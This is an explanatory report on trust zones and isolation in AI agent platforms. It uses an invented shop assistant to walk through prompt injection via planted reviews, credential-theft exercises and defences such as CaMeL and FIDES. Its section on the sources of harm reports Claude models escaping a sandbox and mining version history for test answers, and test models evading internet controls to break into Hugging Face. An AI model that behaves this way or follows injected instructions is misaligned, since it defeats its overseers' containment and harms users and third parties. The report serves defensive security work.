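# Trust zones and isolation in AI systems: how orchestration and policy enforcement failures spread

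## The parts of an AI agent platform

An AI agent platform connects a language model to other software so that the model can look up records, run programs and make changes as well as answer questions. A company might use one to handle customer service or write code. The platform's parts deserve very different amounts of trust, because some hold payment data and passwords while others read text that anyone on the internet can write. Security engineers therefore sort the parts into trust zones, which are sets of components they trust to the same degree, and try to keep a failure in one zone from spreading to the rest. This is difficult because the parts must be able to reach one another for the platform to be useful.

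A large language model (LLM) takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. By itself it only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers add software that turns some of that text into action over several steps. The software developer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*). A tool is a function or service that the agent can call to read data or change something, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, also counts external data sources, memory and planning workflows among the parts, and notes that some agents create further agents to handle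 pieces of a task. The orchestrator decides which agent, tool or service acts next and with what input. It may be a model, an ordinary program or a combination of the two.

Most tools require a credential, such as a key, token or password, that gives its holder access to a system. A service normally grants that access to anyone who sends a valid credential. An intruder who steals an agent's key can therefore impersonate that agent, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn.

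### An online shop's assistant

As an example, an invented online shop has built an assistant for its customers from eight components. In the table, one component "acts on" another if it can send requests that the other will carry out or code that the other will run.

| Component | What it does | What it can read | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Uses a model to choose the next step, then passes the work on | The shop's instructions, the customer's messages, every answer that comes back | Review reader, code sandbox, tool gateway |
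| Review reader | Summarises product reviews, using a second model | Reviews that any buyer can write | Nothing |
| Code sandbox | Runs short programs that the orchestrator's model writes | Those programs, their data, software packages | Package mirror |
| Tool gateway | Checks each tool request against the shop's rules and forwards it or refuses it | The request, the customer's identity, the rules, credentials | Order database, refund service, secrets store |
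| Order database | Stores orders | Names, addresses, purchases | Nothing |
| Refund service | Sends money back to a customer's card | Order numbers and amounts | Nothing |
| Package mirror | Keeps copies of public software packages | Packages from the internet, requests from the sandbox | Code sandbox |
| Secrets store | Keeps the credentials for the database and the refund service | Its own contents | Nothing |

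The orchestrator cannot directly access the money or the customer records. It can only send requests to the gateway, which acts on all three components that hold something valuable.

The sandbox and the package mirror are the only two parts that act on each other. Programs often need packages, which are ready-made code that other programmers publish. The mirror supplies them so that the sandbox doesn't need an open internet connection. The sandbox runs what the mirror supplies, and its requests cause the mirror to fetch and store files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the company gave sandboxed models access to a package service on its own network.

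A sandbox is a restricted environment in which untrusted code or an agent's actions run. Engineers often build one from a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of running programs with its own view of the files and the network. An ordinary container shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes both kinds of sandbox. In the company's chat service, its Claude models run code in a container whose files last for one session. The first version of its desktop assistant, Cowork, ran inside a virtual machine.

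### One request from start to finish

Suppose a signed-in customer writes that a $39 kettle leaks, asks whether other buyers have had the same problem, and asks for a refund. The shop's website sends the orchestrator the message and a signed token that proves who the customer is. The orchestrator combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message into a prompt for its model.

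The model replies with a structured request, in effect "summarise the reviews of this kettle", but cannot carry it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits the request, ordinary code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model receives only the developer's description of the tool and the result the code returns. Here the orchestrator sends the job to the review reader, which goes through the reviews and returns a paragraph. The orchestrator adds that paragraph to the text so far and sends it all to the model again.

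Next, the model generates a request for the customer's order, and the gateway checks it against the policy rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells such a gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the caller, the tool, the resource and the call's inputs as factors a basic rule can take into account. If the rules allow the lookup, the shop's gateway fetches the database credential from the secrets store, runs the query and returns the order record without exposing the credential to the orchestrator or its model.

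The refund takes the same route. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule that would suit the shop, described as letting one named user process refunds of $500 or less. (The rule as written permits only amounts below 500, so a gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500, because it enforces the rule's text and not its author's intent.) AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that facts about the user arrive in a token that the model cannot alter, whereas the inputs of the call come from the model. The shop's gateway can therefore verify who the customer is and that $39 is under the limit, but not whether the kettle leaks.

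If the check passes, the refund service pays the customer, the confirmation returns through the gateway to the orchestrator, and the model writes a reply. This request didn't use the sandbox, but if the customer had uploaded a year of receipts and asked for a total, the model would have written a short program and the orchestrator would have sent it to the sandbox to run.

Real requests can require many exchanges between components. In *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026) recorded every exchange in one request. A portfolio manager asked an agent about the carbon intensity of four shareholdings, and the answer took 27 exchanges. Across seven test questions, the count ranged from 5, for a question the agent declined, to 41. The model only chose the next step and wrote text, and conventional software did everything else.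 The architecture also separates the decision to request an action from the authority to perform it. But Yu and colleagues add that this separation is only a logical one until the parts also have separate credentials and privileges, and the same caution applies to the shop's table.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

The orchestrator's model receives everything it reads as one sequence of tokens, including the shop's instructions, the customer's complaint, the summary of the reviews and the order record. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve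 it, and the model does so.

Older technologies also mixed commands with data until they were redesigned. Telephone exchanges once took their control signals over the same line as the caller's voice, so a whistle of the right pitch could operate them. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that the solution was to move the commands to a separate channel. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which attackers entered commands into the text boxes of web pages, until programmers began to send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database engine could not confuse them. An LLM has no such second channel. David C observes that inside the model there is only ever a "next token", and therefore thinks prompt injection may never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection did.

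Developers label text as coming from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train models to give each source its proper weight. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to detect which label the model was registering. They used identical passages under different labels, so the classifier could learn only from the labels. They then labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, including passages of the model's own reasoning. The way those passages sounded outweighed their label, and the classifier still assigned them an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning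 and a 2% probability of being the user's words.

That result comes from one conversation and one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers also linked the confusion to behaviour. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. In a separate test, they reworded injected text to remove its style but keep its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that style causes the mistake.

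Models have become much harder to fool, but they still don't resist injection reliably. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, single injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, since superseded, about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapted to each failure, the success rate was 5 to 6%. A shop that reads thousands of reviews a day gives attackers far more than 100 chances. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Nobody has proved this, but the record so far gives little reason to doubt it.

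### Why the connections carry most of the risk

A model that has accepted a false instruction can only write text, so the effect depends on where that text goes. According to David C, an attacker could do as much damage through the model as they could with direct access to the tools it can call.

In the shop, suppose a rival seller plants an instruction in a review of the kettle. The review reader takes no actions itself, but its summary goes back to the orchestrator, whose model reads it in the same stream as everything else. If the instruction survives the summary and the model follows it, the model asks the gateway for a refund that the customer never requested. The gateway approves it because the customer is signed in, the tool is permitted and the amount is under the limit. Every component has worked as designed, yet a stranger with no access to the refund service has triggered a payment.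 The table records who may give orders to whom, but answers travel back along the same lines, and a model that receives an answer can mistake it for an order.

The security consultancy NCC Group has attacked dozens of AI applications on behalf of their owners. It reports, from its testers' experience and without a count, that the most serious weaknesses came from mistaken assumptions about how models interact with the conventional software around them, and seldom from the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agent products. In all eleven, information flowed to or from a place where it should not have. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases share a pattern but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

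Attacks can also spread through the connections between a platform's parts without any prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent with a scheduling component from an outside supplier. An attacker takes over the component. The agent then relies on permissions it checked once, at start-up, to call account functions that should need a fresh check each time. From there, the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

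Some harm comes from the model's answer alone. An assistant that quotes the wrong deadline for returns can cost a customer money without calling any tools, but this kind of harm is limited to the people who read the answer.

### Three starting points of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks of its own agents by who or what sets them off: a user, the model or an outside attacker.

User misuse covers carelessness as well as malice. A customer of the shop may lie about the kettle. An employee may tell an agent to skip a check that has become a nuisance, or to run a destructive command that the employee doesn't understand.

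Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody asked for. The shop's model might start refunding customers who had only asked a question, because refunds end conversations pleasantly. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. A more capable model misreads fewer situations but finds more ways around restrictions. In the most serious known case, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

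Outsiders can attack through text, as the rival seller does, or use conventional methods, such as tampering with a public package that the shop's mirror will later copy or exploiting a bug in the gateway.

A single event can fall into more than one category. In February 2026, in an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The prompt included, among routine steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it, and in 25 repetitions the agent complied 24 times. The harm began with an attacker, but the instruction came from a legitimate user, and the model had no reason to treat it as anything else. The shop's gateway would have the same problem, because a customer's lie, an overly helpful model and a rival's planted review would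 all produce the same request for a $39 refund to a signed-in customer.

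## What a trust zone is

A trust zone is a set of components that the system's owner trusts equally and that can reach each other without a further check. A trust boundary is the line between two zones, where a component must check a request or a piece of data before it crosses. The shop's gateway is on the boundary between the parts of the platform that the shop can rely on and the parts that strangers can influence.

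Two components that cannot reach each other are in separate zones, even if the owner trusts them equally, because an intruder who takes over one gains nothing in the other. If they can reach each other freely, an intruder in the weaker one can get into the stronger one, so the owner has no good reason to trust either more than the weaker one deserves.

### Origins in factories and office networks

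The idea comes from industrial plants. ISAGCA, the cybersecurity alliance of the International Society of Automation (ISA), writes in its post *How to Define Zones and Conduits* that the society's ISA99 committee introduced the idea well before the first standard appeared. That standard, ISA (2007), aimed to explain how engineers can group a control system's components to manage its security. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then adapted the American text as *Industrial communication networks* (2009), part of the series now known as IEC 62443.

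In this series, a zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels that connect zones. A later part, ISA (2020), requires engineers to partition a system into zones and conduits, assess the risk to each, and set a target security level for each. ISAGCA adds that a partition drawn before the detailed risk assessment is only a first attempt. It also complains that other organisations now use the same words differently.

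*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paper that deals with office networks and cloud services, defines an "implicit trust zone" as the area behind a checkpoint, where everything is trusted at least to the level that the checkpoint established. In the paper's airport example, passengers go through security once and then mingle with staff and crew around the boarding gates without being screened again. The checkpoint consists of a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which lets the request through or stops it. Because the checkpoint can't apply rules to what happens behind it, Rose and colleagues conclude that the zone should be as small as possible.

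IEC 62443 therefore bases zones on what the equipment needs, while NIST bases them on where the last check is. The two approaches give different results when an owner has assigned two components different requirements but never put a check between them. In that case, NIST's approach better indicates what an intruder can do, so this report's definition follows it.

### Segments, domains, tenants and sandboxes

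A network segment is a part of a network whose machines can exchange traffic without a router or firewall in between. The shop's order database and package mirror might share a segment, but if the database rejects requests without the gateway's credential, the two are in different zones.

A security domain is a set of systems under one policy and one administrator, often with a single login. One team could run all eight of the shop's components as one domain, even though it should trust the review reader far less than the secrets store. A tenant is a customer whose data and users a shared service keeps separate from those of other customers. If the shop rented its assistant from a supplier, the whole shop would be one tenant, with several trust zones inside its account.

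A zone can also be larger than a sandbox. The shop's code sandbox restricts the programs inside it, but the package mirror outside sends it code and accepts its requests, and nothing inspects the code or the requests. An intruder in either system can attack the other, so the sandbox's boundary is not a trust boundary where it connects to the mirror.

### Drawing the zones

An engineer can draw zones by asking who can write to each component's inputs, what authority the component holds, and how much harm its compromise would cause. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate work to each other, applies the first question strictly. It classes as untrusted exactly those components that an attacker can influence, including model outputs, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents. The first question also applies to old inputs. *Clawed and Dangerous*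 (2026), a study of open agent systems, places one of its seven trust boundaries between an agent's memory and its future sessions, because the agent may later retrieve what someone else caused it to store.

Applied to the shop, the questions give these answers:

| Component | Who can write to its inputs | Authority | Cost of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review reader | Any buyer | None | False summaries |
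| Orchestrator | The customer, and any buyer through the summaries | Makes requests in the signed-in customer's name | Unwanted refunds under the limit, signed-in customers' order details |
| Code sandbox | The orchestrator's model, package authors | Runs code | The data in the current job, wrong totals |
| Package mirror | Package authors, the sandbox | Connects to the internet, supplies code | Hostile code in later jobs, a route out to the internet |
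| Tool gateway | The orchestrator, staff who write the rules | Uses both credentials | All customer records, refunds of any size |
| Secrets store | The gateway, staff | Releases both credentials | All customer records, refunds of any size |
| Order database | The gateway | Holds the records | All customer records |
| Refund service | The gateway | Pays out money | Refunds of any size |

Only the gateway and the secrets store have similar enough answers to share a zone, because anyone who controls the gateway can already obtain both credentials. The shop should therefore have seven zones.

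The last step is to find the component that checks what crosses each connection between zones. If traffic passes unchecked in both directions, the two zones are really one. In the shop, the gateway checks the orchestrator's requests, and the database and the refund service each require their own credential. But nothing checks what passes between the orchestrator and the review reader, between the orchestrator and the sandbox, or between the sandbox and the mirror. Those four components form a single zone, so the shop as built has four zones instead of seven. A stranger's review or a tampered package enters the same zone as the model that makes requests in customers' names. To separate these components into their own zones, the shop would have to check summaries, program results, and packages.

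### The four zones of VeriWeave Govern

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, September 2026) proposes a more general division for company platforms. The *planner zone* holds the language model and any software that retrieves documents for it or coordinates several agents. The *context zone* supplies facts that the planner must not be able to invent, such as who is asking, how sensitive the data is, and which policies and approvals are in force. The *governance zone* uses those facts to check a proposed action and returns a decision to allow it, deny it or send it to a person for review. It runs fixed rules without a language model, and the researchers want it small enough to audit. The *execution zone* contains the tools that change things and the systems through which people give approval, and it acts only on an explicit decision from the governance zone.

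In the shop, the orchestrator and the review reader would belong to the planner zone, the gateway to the governance zone, and the refund service to the execution zone. The signed token that identifies the customer would come from the context zone. The code sandbox is harder to place. It belongs on the untrusted side with the planner, even though it runs code, because a model writes its programs and strangers write its packages.

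The planner counts as untrusted even if nobody has attacked it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that a model can resist a prompt attack and still request something the company forbids, and that a harmless request can still lack a required approval. They also argue that certification is circular and adds nothing when the component that proposes an action also certifies it. The planner may therefore propose anything, but its proposals don't authorize any action.

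One of their results seems to count against this. They gave 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law to two human annotators, who agreed on every one. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched the annotators in 146 cases, while VeriWeave's fixed rules matched them in 120. Neither allowed anything that the annotators would have stopped. A model can evidently judge such cases well. But Gemma was not tested on the researchers' other benchmark, which included forged signatures, outdated approvals and other attempts to obtain a wrongful approval, so its score on the legal cases is little evidence of how well it would resist someone trying to mislead it.

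*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) separates orchestration, control, execution and a store of engineering facts, which correspond fairly closely to VeriWeave's zones. It also requires a different kind of record at each of five boundaries, on the grounds that one all-purpose token would hide what each check is meant to establish.

*AgentKernel* (2026) differs on a more important point. It divides the system into an untrusted "input world", a protected "agent core" and an "output world" with minimal privileges, and puts the model's reasoning in the protected core. VeriWeave's placement looks safer because models don't reliably separate data from instructions. A core that reads web pages is protected only if something reliably cleans the pages first, and *AgentKernel* itself reports that most current agent frameworks leave such crossings between zones unguarded.

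### Hard cases

Two running copies of the same model can belong to different trust zones. Suppose the shop uses one model for both the review reader and the orchestrator. The copies share weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Reading doesn't change the weights, so a hostile review cannot pass through them from one job to the other. Each copy has its own text, tools and credentials, so it is a separate component.

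*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a low-privilege planner reads untrusted documents and can only propose actions. A high-privilege worker carries out authorised actions through a gate and reads only labelled summaries or extracted fields. The design relies on the gate to stop the planner from triggering anything directly, rather than on perfect cleaning of the documents. Separate zones limit what each copy of a model can reach, but they don't make the copies' mistakes independent. If both roles ran on the same weights, wording that fooled one copy might well fool the other, and anyone who could tamper with the weights would control both.

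Some policy engines, the programs that evaluate access rules, run plug-ins from other suppliers in their own process, so the plug-ins and the engine share memory. Sharma and Shah (2026) warn in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* that such a plug-in can manipulate that memory or bypass the official interface, and that sharing a process is no reason to trust it. Under the definition, the plug-in and the engine are in one zone because there is no check between them. The owner has to either vet the plug-in as strictly as the engine or move it to a separate process or sandbox, which Sharma and Shah suggest for high-assurance systems.

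A log records what an agent did, so some of its content inevitably comes from the untrusted side. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design in which the record can be trusted even though the agent is not. A small core program writes the log, and the agents and tools remain outside that program.

Cryptography helps less here than one might expect. VeriWeave stores with each record a hash, a short digest that changes if its input changes, and computes it from the record and the previous hash:

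hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ Rᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is the i-th record, hᵢ is its hash, SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Editing an old record breaks every later link in the chain. But an attacker with full control of the store can recompute all the links, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge. So the owner has to keep the latest hash somewhere else, or authenticate it with a key the attacker doesn't have.

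Whether to trust the log's storage is thus a separate question from whether to trust its text. The storage can belong to a trusted zone if only a trusted component can add entries and nobody can alter existing ones. The text is still only as trustworthy as whoever wrote it, and a model that later reads the log to investigate an incident could follow an instruction that an attacker left there.

### The zero-trust objection

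A security engineer might object that trust zones are the mistake the industry has spent twenty years correcting. Companies used to defend the edge of the network and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Rose and colleagues trace the move away from this approach to work at the US Department of Defense and to the Jericho Forum, which in 2004 publicised the case against trusting a machine because of its location on the network. John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester, later named the new approach zero trust. The principles Rose and colleagues set out for it include treating no resource as inherently trustworthy, assuming an attacker is already on the network, and granting access one session at a time. On this view, a component should never be trusted more because it belongs to a zone.

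The objection is correct about large zones, especially those made up of whatever is plugged into the same network. But zero trust makes zones smaller and does not abolish them. The same NIST document describes its aim as "shrinking implicit trust zones" and still shows a trust zone behind every enforcement point. It also notes that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters of some kind. One example is microsegmentation, which draws a boundary around each workload, such as a single program or virtual machine. According to another ISAGCA post, engineers in industrial settings also divide the network into zones and write rules for what crosses between them, whichever of the competing guidelines they follow.

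Trust zones can't shrink to nothing, because somebody has to trust the component that does the checking. VeriWeave's results assume that the governance service, the policy files, the source of identities and the cryptographic keys are all uncompromised. Checking those too would require another checker with its own keys. Zero trust is also less useful for the part of the shop that is open to the public. Rose and colleagues note that their principles don't apply to anonymous members of the public, because an organisation can't impose its internal policies on them, though it may be able to apply some of those policies to registered customers.

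### The price of separation

Every boundary adds work. In the October 2026 reference architecture, one question about four shareholdings took 27 exchanges. Yu and colleagues list that number as a drawback of separation, along with extra interfaces, delay and new ways for a distributed system to fail. The number overstates the added work because they count a request and its reply as two exchanges, and because eight of the 27 fetched figures for the individual companies, which any design would have had to do. They didn't build an undivided version for comparison, so how many exchanges separation added is unknown.

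The checks themselves add little delay. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports that evaluating a typical set of rules added less than a millisecond to each tool call in the company's internal tests. VeriWeave does more work per request, including verifying evidence and writing the log, and averaged about 10 milliseconds with four requests running at once. At that rate, checking all 27 exchanges would add roughly a quarter of a second, compared with 1.34 seconds for a single call to Gemma in the VeriWeave study.

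The larger burden is on people's time. In all 30 cases where VeriWeave disagreed with the annotators, it sent a request to human review that both annotators would have allowed. They had marked 80 of the 150 cases as allowable, so the system held up more than a third of the legitimate requests. These needless reviews come more from the rules than from the separation, since two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, produced the same number when the researchers loaded them with equivalent policies. But a boundary has to enforce some set of rules, and cautious ones are the natural choice when the planner is untrusted. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that too many reviews can lead staff to approve requests mechanically or bypass the gate.

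Yu and colleagues advise engineers to run components separately only where they need different credentials, levels of trust, or schedules for scaling and updates. Otherwise components can share a machine, as long as it is clear which one enforces which rule. They also caution that separation does not keep data confidential by itself. If the shop rents its model from an outside company, that company receives every order record the orchestrator adds to the prompt.

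## Passing data between zones without passing instructions

The shop's orchestrator needs to receive buyers' opinions of the kettle without following instructions in their reviews. The review reader is of little use to the orchestrator if it passes nothing on, but if it passes on ordinary text, the two components share a zone. Designers have therefore looked for ways to pass information across a trust boundary without passing instructions.

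### How untrusted text contaminates a model

After a model has read text from an untrusted zone, nobody can be sure whether its output follows its owner's instructions or a stranger's. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler (2025), a technical director at NCC Group, calls eliminating prompt injection a lost cause and says that any model that reads untrusted data "becomes an agent of that data". The model's output must therefore carry the same label as the least trusted text it has read. A summary of untrusted reviews is also untrusted, because whoever planted a review may have dictated the summary. If another model reads the summary, its output becomes untrusted too.

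Kenneth Biba, then at the MITRE Corporation, developed a rule for this in the 1970s. He gave every program and piece of data an integrity level, a measure of how far the owner can rely on it. Under Biba's strict rule, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. A looser version lets the program read anything, but the program's level then drops to that of the lowest data it has read. The strict rule would bar the shop's orchestrator from reading reviews at all, while the looser one would let it read them but not request refunds afterwards.

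Information-flow control automates such rules. Software attaches a label to each value and works out the label of anything that depends on it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use T for trusted and U for untrusted. If a value z depends on x and y, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

where ⊔, the "join", picks the more restrictive of the two labels, so T ⊔ U = U. A second label lists who may read the value, and there the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. Suppose anyone may read the reviews but only the customer and the shop may read the order. A message that draws on both is untrusted, and only the customer and the shop may read it. These labels depend on where a value came from and ignore what it says, because the aim is to control what untrusted text can influence, however harmless it looks.

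### NCC Group's three patterns

NCC Group recommends three designs that keep untrusted text away from any model with authority. It says they have worked in real deployments, but gives no measurements.

In the *gatekeeper* pattern, the model that talks to the customer can request refunds but never receives a review. When the customer asks about leaks, this model outputs a request for a summary. Ordinary code then starts a second model instance that has the reviews but no sensitive tools. The code combines the two outputs and shows them to the customer, but replaces the summary with a placeholder in the history it sends back to the first model. Both instances can run on the same underlying model. The code must keep the summary hidden from the first model for the whole conversation. If the customer asks which of the listed faults is worst, the code must send that question to the second instance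 too, because the first model never received the list.

The *orchestration tree* suits applications with many tasks. A root orchestrator receives the customer's request and a list of the models that ran recently, then picks a single-purpose model, called a leaf. It never receives the leaf's answer. When the choice of leaf depends on further data, such as a product description, an intermediate model called a branch reads that data and chooses among its own leaves. Information flows only downwards, so a hostile product description might mislead one branch but cannot reach the root. A leaf that reads public text should not be able to change private records. Developers who want to pass one leaf's output to another must check for themselves that the second can safely read whatever the first has read. The root remains a single point of failure if hostile text reaches it some other way.

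In a *state machine*, the application moves between modes, each with only the functions it needs. The shop's assistant might start in general conversation and move to a review state or a refund state. A planted review could try to push it from the review state to the refund state. To prevent this, code can mask the summary and let the model choose the next state from the customer's words alone. Alternatively, it can allow the move but start the refund state with no earlier output and require new input from the customer. NCC Group's remaining option is to run each state as its own orchestration tree. Large state machines become hard to debug, and customers get frustrated when they land in a state that lacks the function they want.

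### Safe types

Masking everything would stop the orchestrator from using the reviews. NCC Group's simplest way to pass information upwards is to convert it to a safe type that cannot hold an instruction, such as a whole number or a choice from a fixed list. Fixed, ordinary code must check the type, because a contaminated model could present a paragraph as a number, and a second model checking the first would be open to the same injection.

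Suppose the kettle has 400 reviews. The shop changes the reader so that it returns the number of reviews that mention a leak and one of three labels, "common fault", "rare fault" or "no known fault". A short program rejects any output that isn't a whole number from 0 to 400 and a label that exactly matches one of the three. The written summary goes straight to the customer's screen.

If the reader follows every instruction in the rival's planted review, it can report 400 leaks instead of 3, or choose "common fault", and the customer may decide against a good kettle. But no permitted value represents a refund request, so the review cannot start a refund for a customer who only asked a question.

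This protection depends on what the shop does with the number. If the orchestrator has instructions to refund automatically whenever more than 50 buyers report a leak, the rival can trigger refunds by inflating the count.

The number of possible values in a type limits how much information an attacker can pass through it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) calculate that a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of influence. The shop's two values have 401 × 3 = 1,203 combinations, or just over 10 bits. But this limit applies to each answer separately, so a program that asked the reader thousands of yes-or-no questions and combined the answers would let an attacker pass free text again.

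### CaMeL fixes the plan first

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the data the tools will return. It writes a program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out every tool call and the conditions for making it. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

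When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never reads. If a customer only asks about leaks, the program would call the tool that reads reviews but not the refund service, and nothing in a review could add a refund call.

Fixing the sequence of tool calls in advance doesn't protect the data passed between them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. An attacker who can post in the channel may supply a different address, and the planned calls would then send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the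 call. A policy that required a trusted recipient would block the message in this example.

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it may refuse one after the agent has done part of the task. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. Their software converts the program into a finite set of states and searches every path for a violation, such as cutting a computer off from the network without the required approval. If it finds one, it describes the offending path to the privileged model, which can try another plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

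### FIDES plans one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. It can also have a quarantined model extract information from the contents, and the result goes into a new variable.

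The model can also open and read a variable. The whole conversation then takes on the variable's label, as in the looser version of Biba's rule. FIDES checks every tool call against that label and the labels of the arguments. One basic policy blocks a consequential call, such as a payment, unless the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. Another blocks sending data unless every recipient is permitted to read it. An owner can relax the requirement that arguments be trusted, for instance to let an agent send a web summary to a recipient the user named.

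FIDES can include safe types in its labels, ranked by how much information they can hold, from a yes-or-no value to a choice from a list to free text. An owner could then let an untrusted yes-or-no value influence a payment but bar untrusted free text from doing so.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office work, travel booking, banking and Slack. Researchers pair each task with attacks planted in the data that the agent's tools return, then count how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task.

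Costa and colleagues used attacks that assume the attacker knows which tools the agent has. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, the benchmark scored three attacks as successful, but the researchers discounted all three after inspecting them, leaving none. The researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, and the owner of a real system would not have a list of those fields.

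The policies made ordinary work harder. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed with no attack under way.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The losses were large in banking and Slack, where over 40% of the tasks are data-dependent, meaning that the agent must read some data to know what to do next. Some banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES is working as designed when it refuses to make a payment based on an untrusted file. In travel, where the policies rarely interfered, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent because GPT-4o handled variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, its score there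 rose from 41% to 68%. Costa and colleagues left safe types out of these tests, so the results don't show how well the types work.

Later reruns of CaMeL also found that few attacks succeeded but that it completed far fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended system. It completed 30% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks in *AgentSys* (2026), 29 of 97 in *SecureClaw* (2026) and 40% in *Kairos* (2026), and at most 0.4% of attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues tested it with and without its policies. On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs without policies and 18 of 48 with them. All these researchers were comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so they had little incentive to tune it. *ToolFence* (2026) also found that CaMeL was much slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because it must write a whole program.

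A benchmark's attack rate can also make labels look more effective than they are. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks by what the attack needed. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never require, so a plan fixed in advance would normally defeat it without any labels. Only the other 47 pairs tested the labels.

Planning ahead lowers task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A model that writes its program before seeing any data has to anticipate what the data might require, and stronger models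 seem to be better at this.

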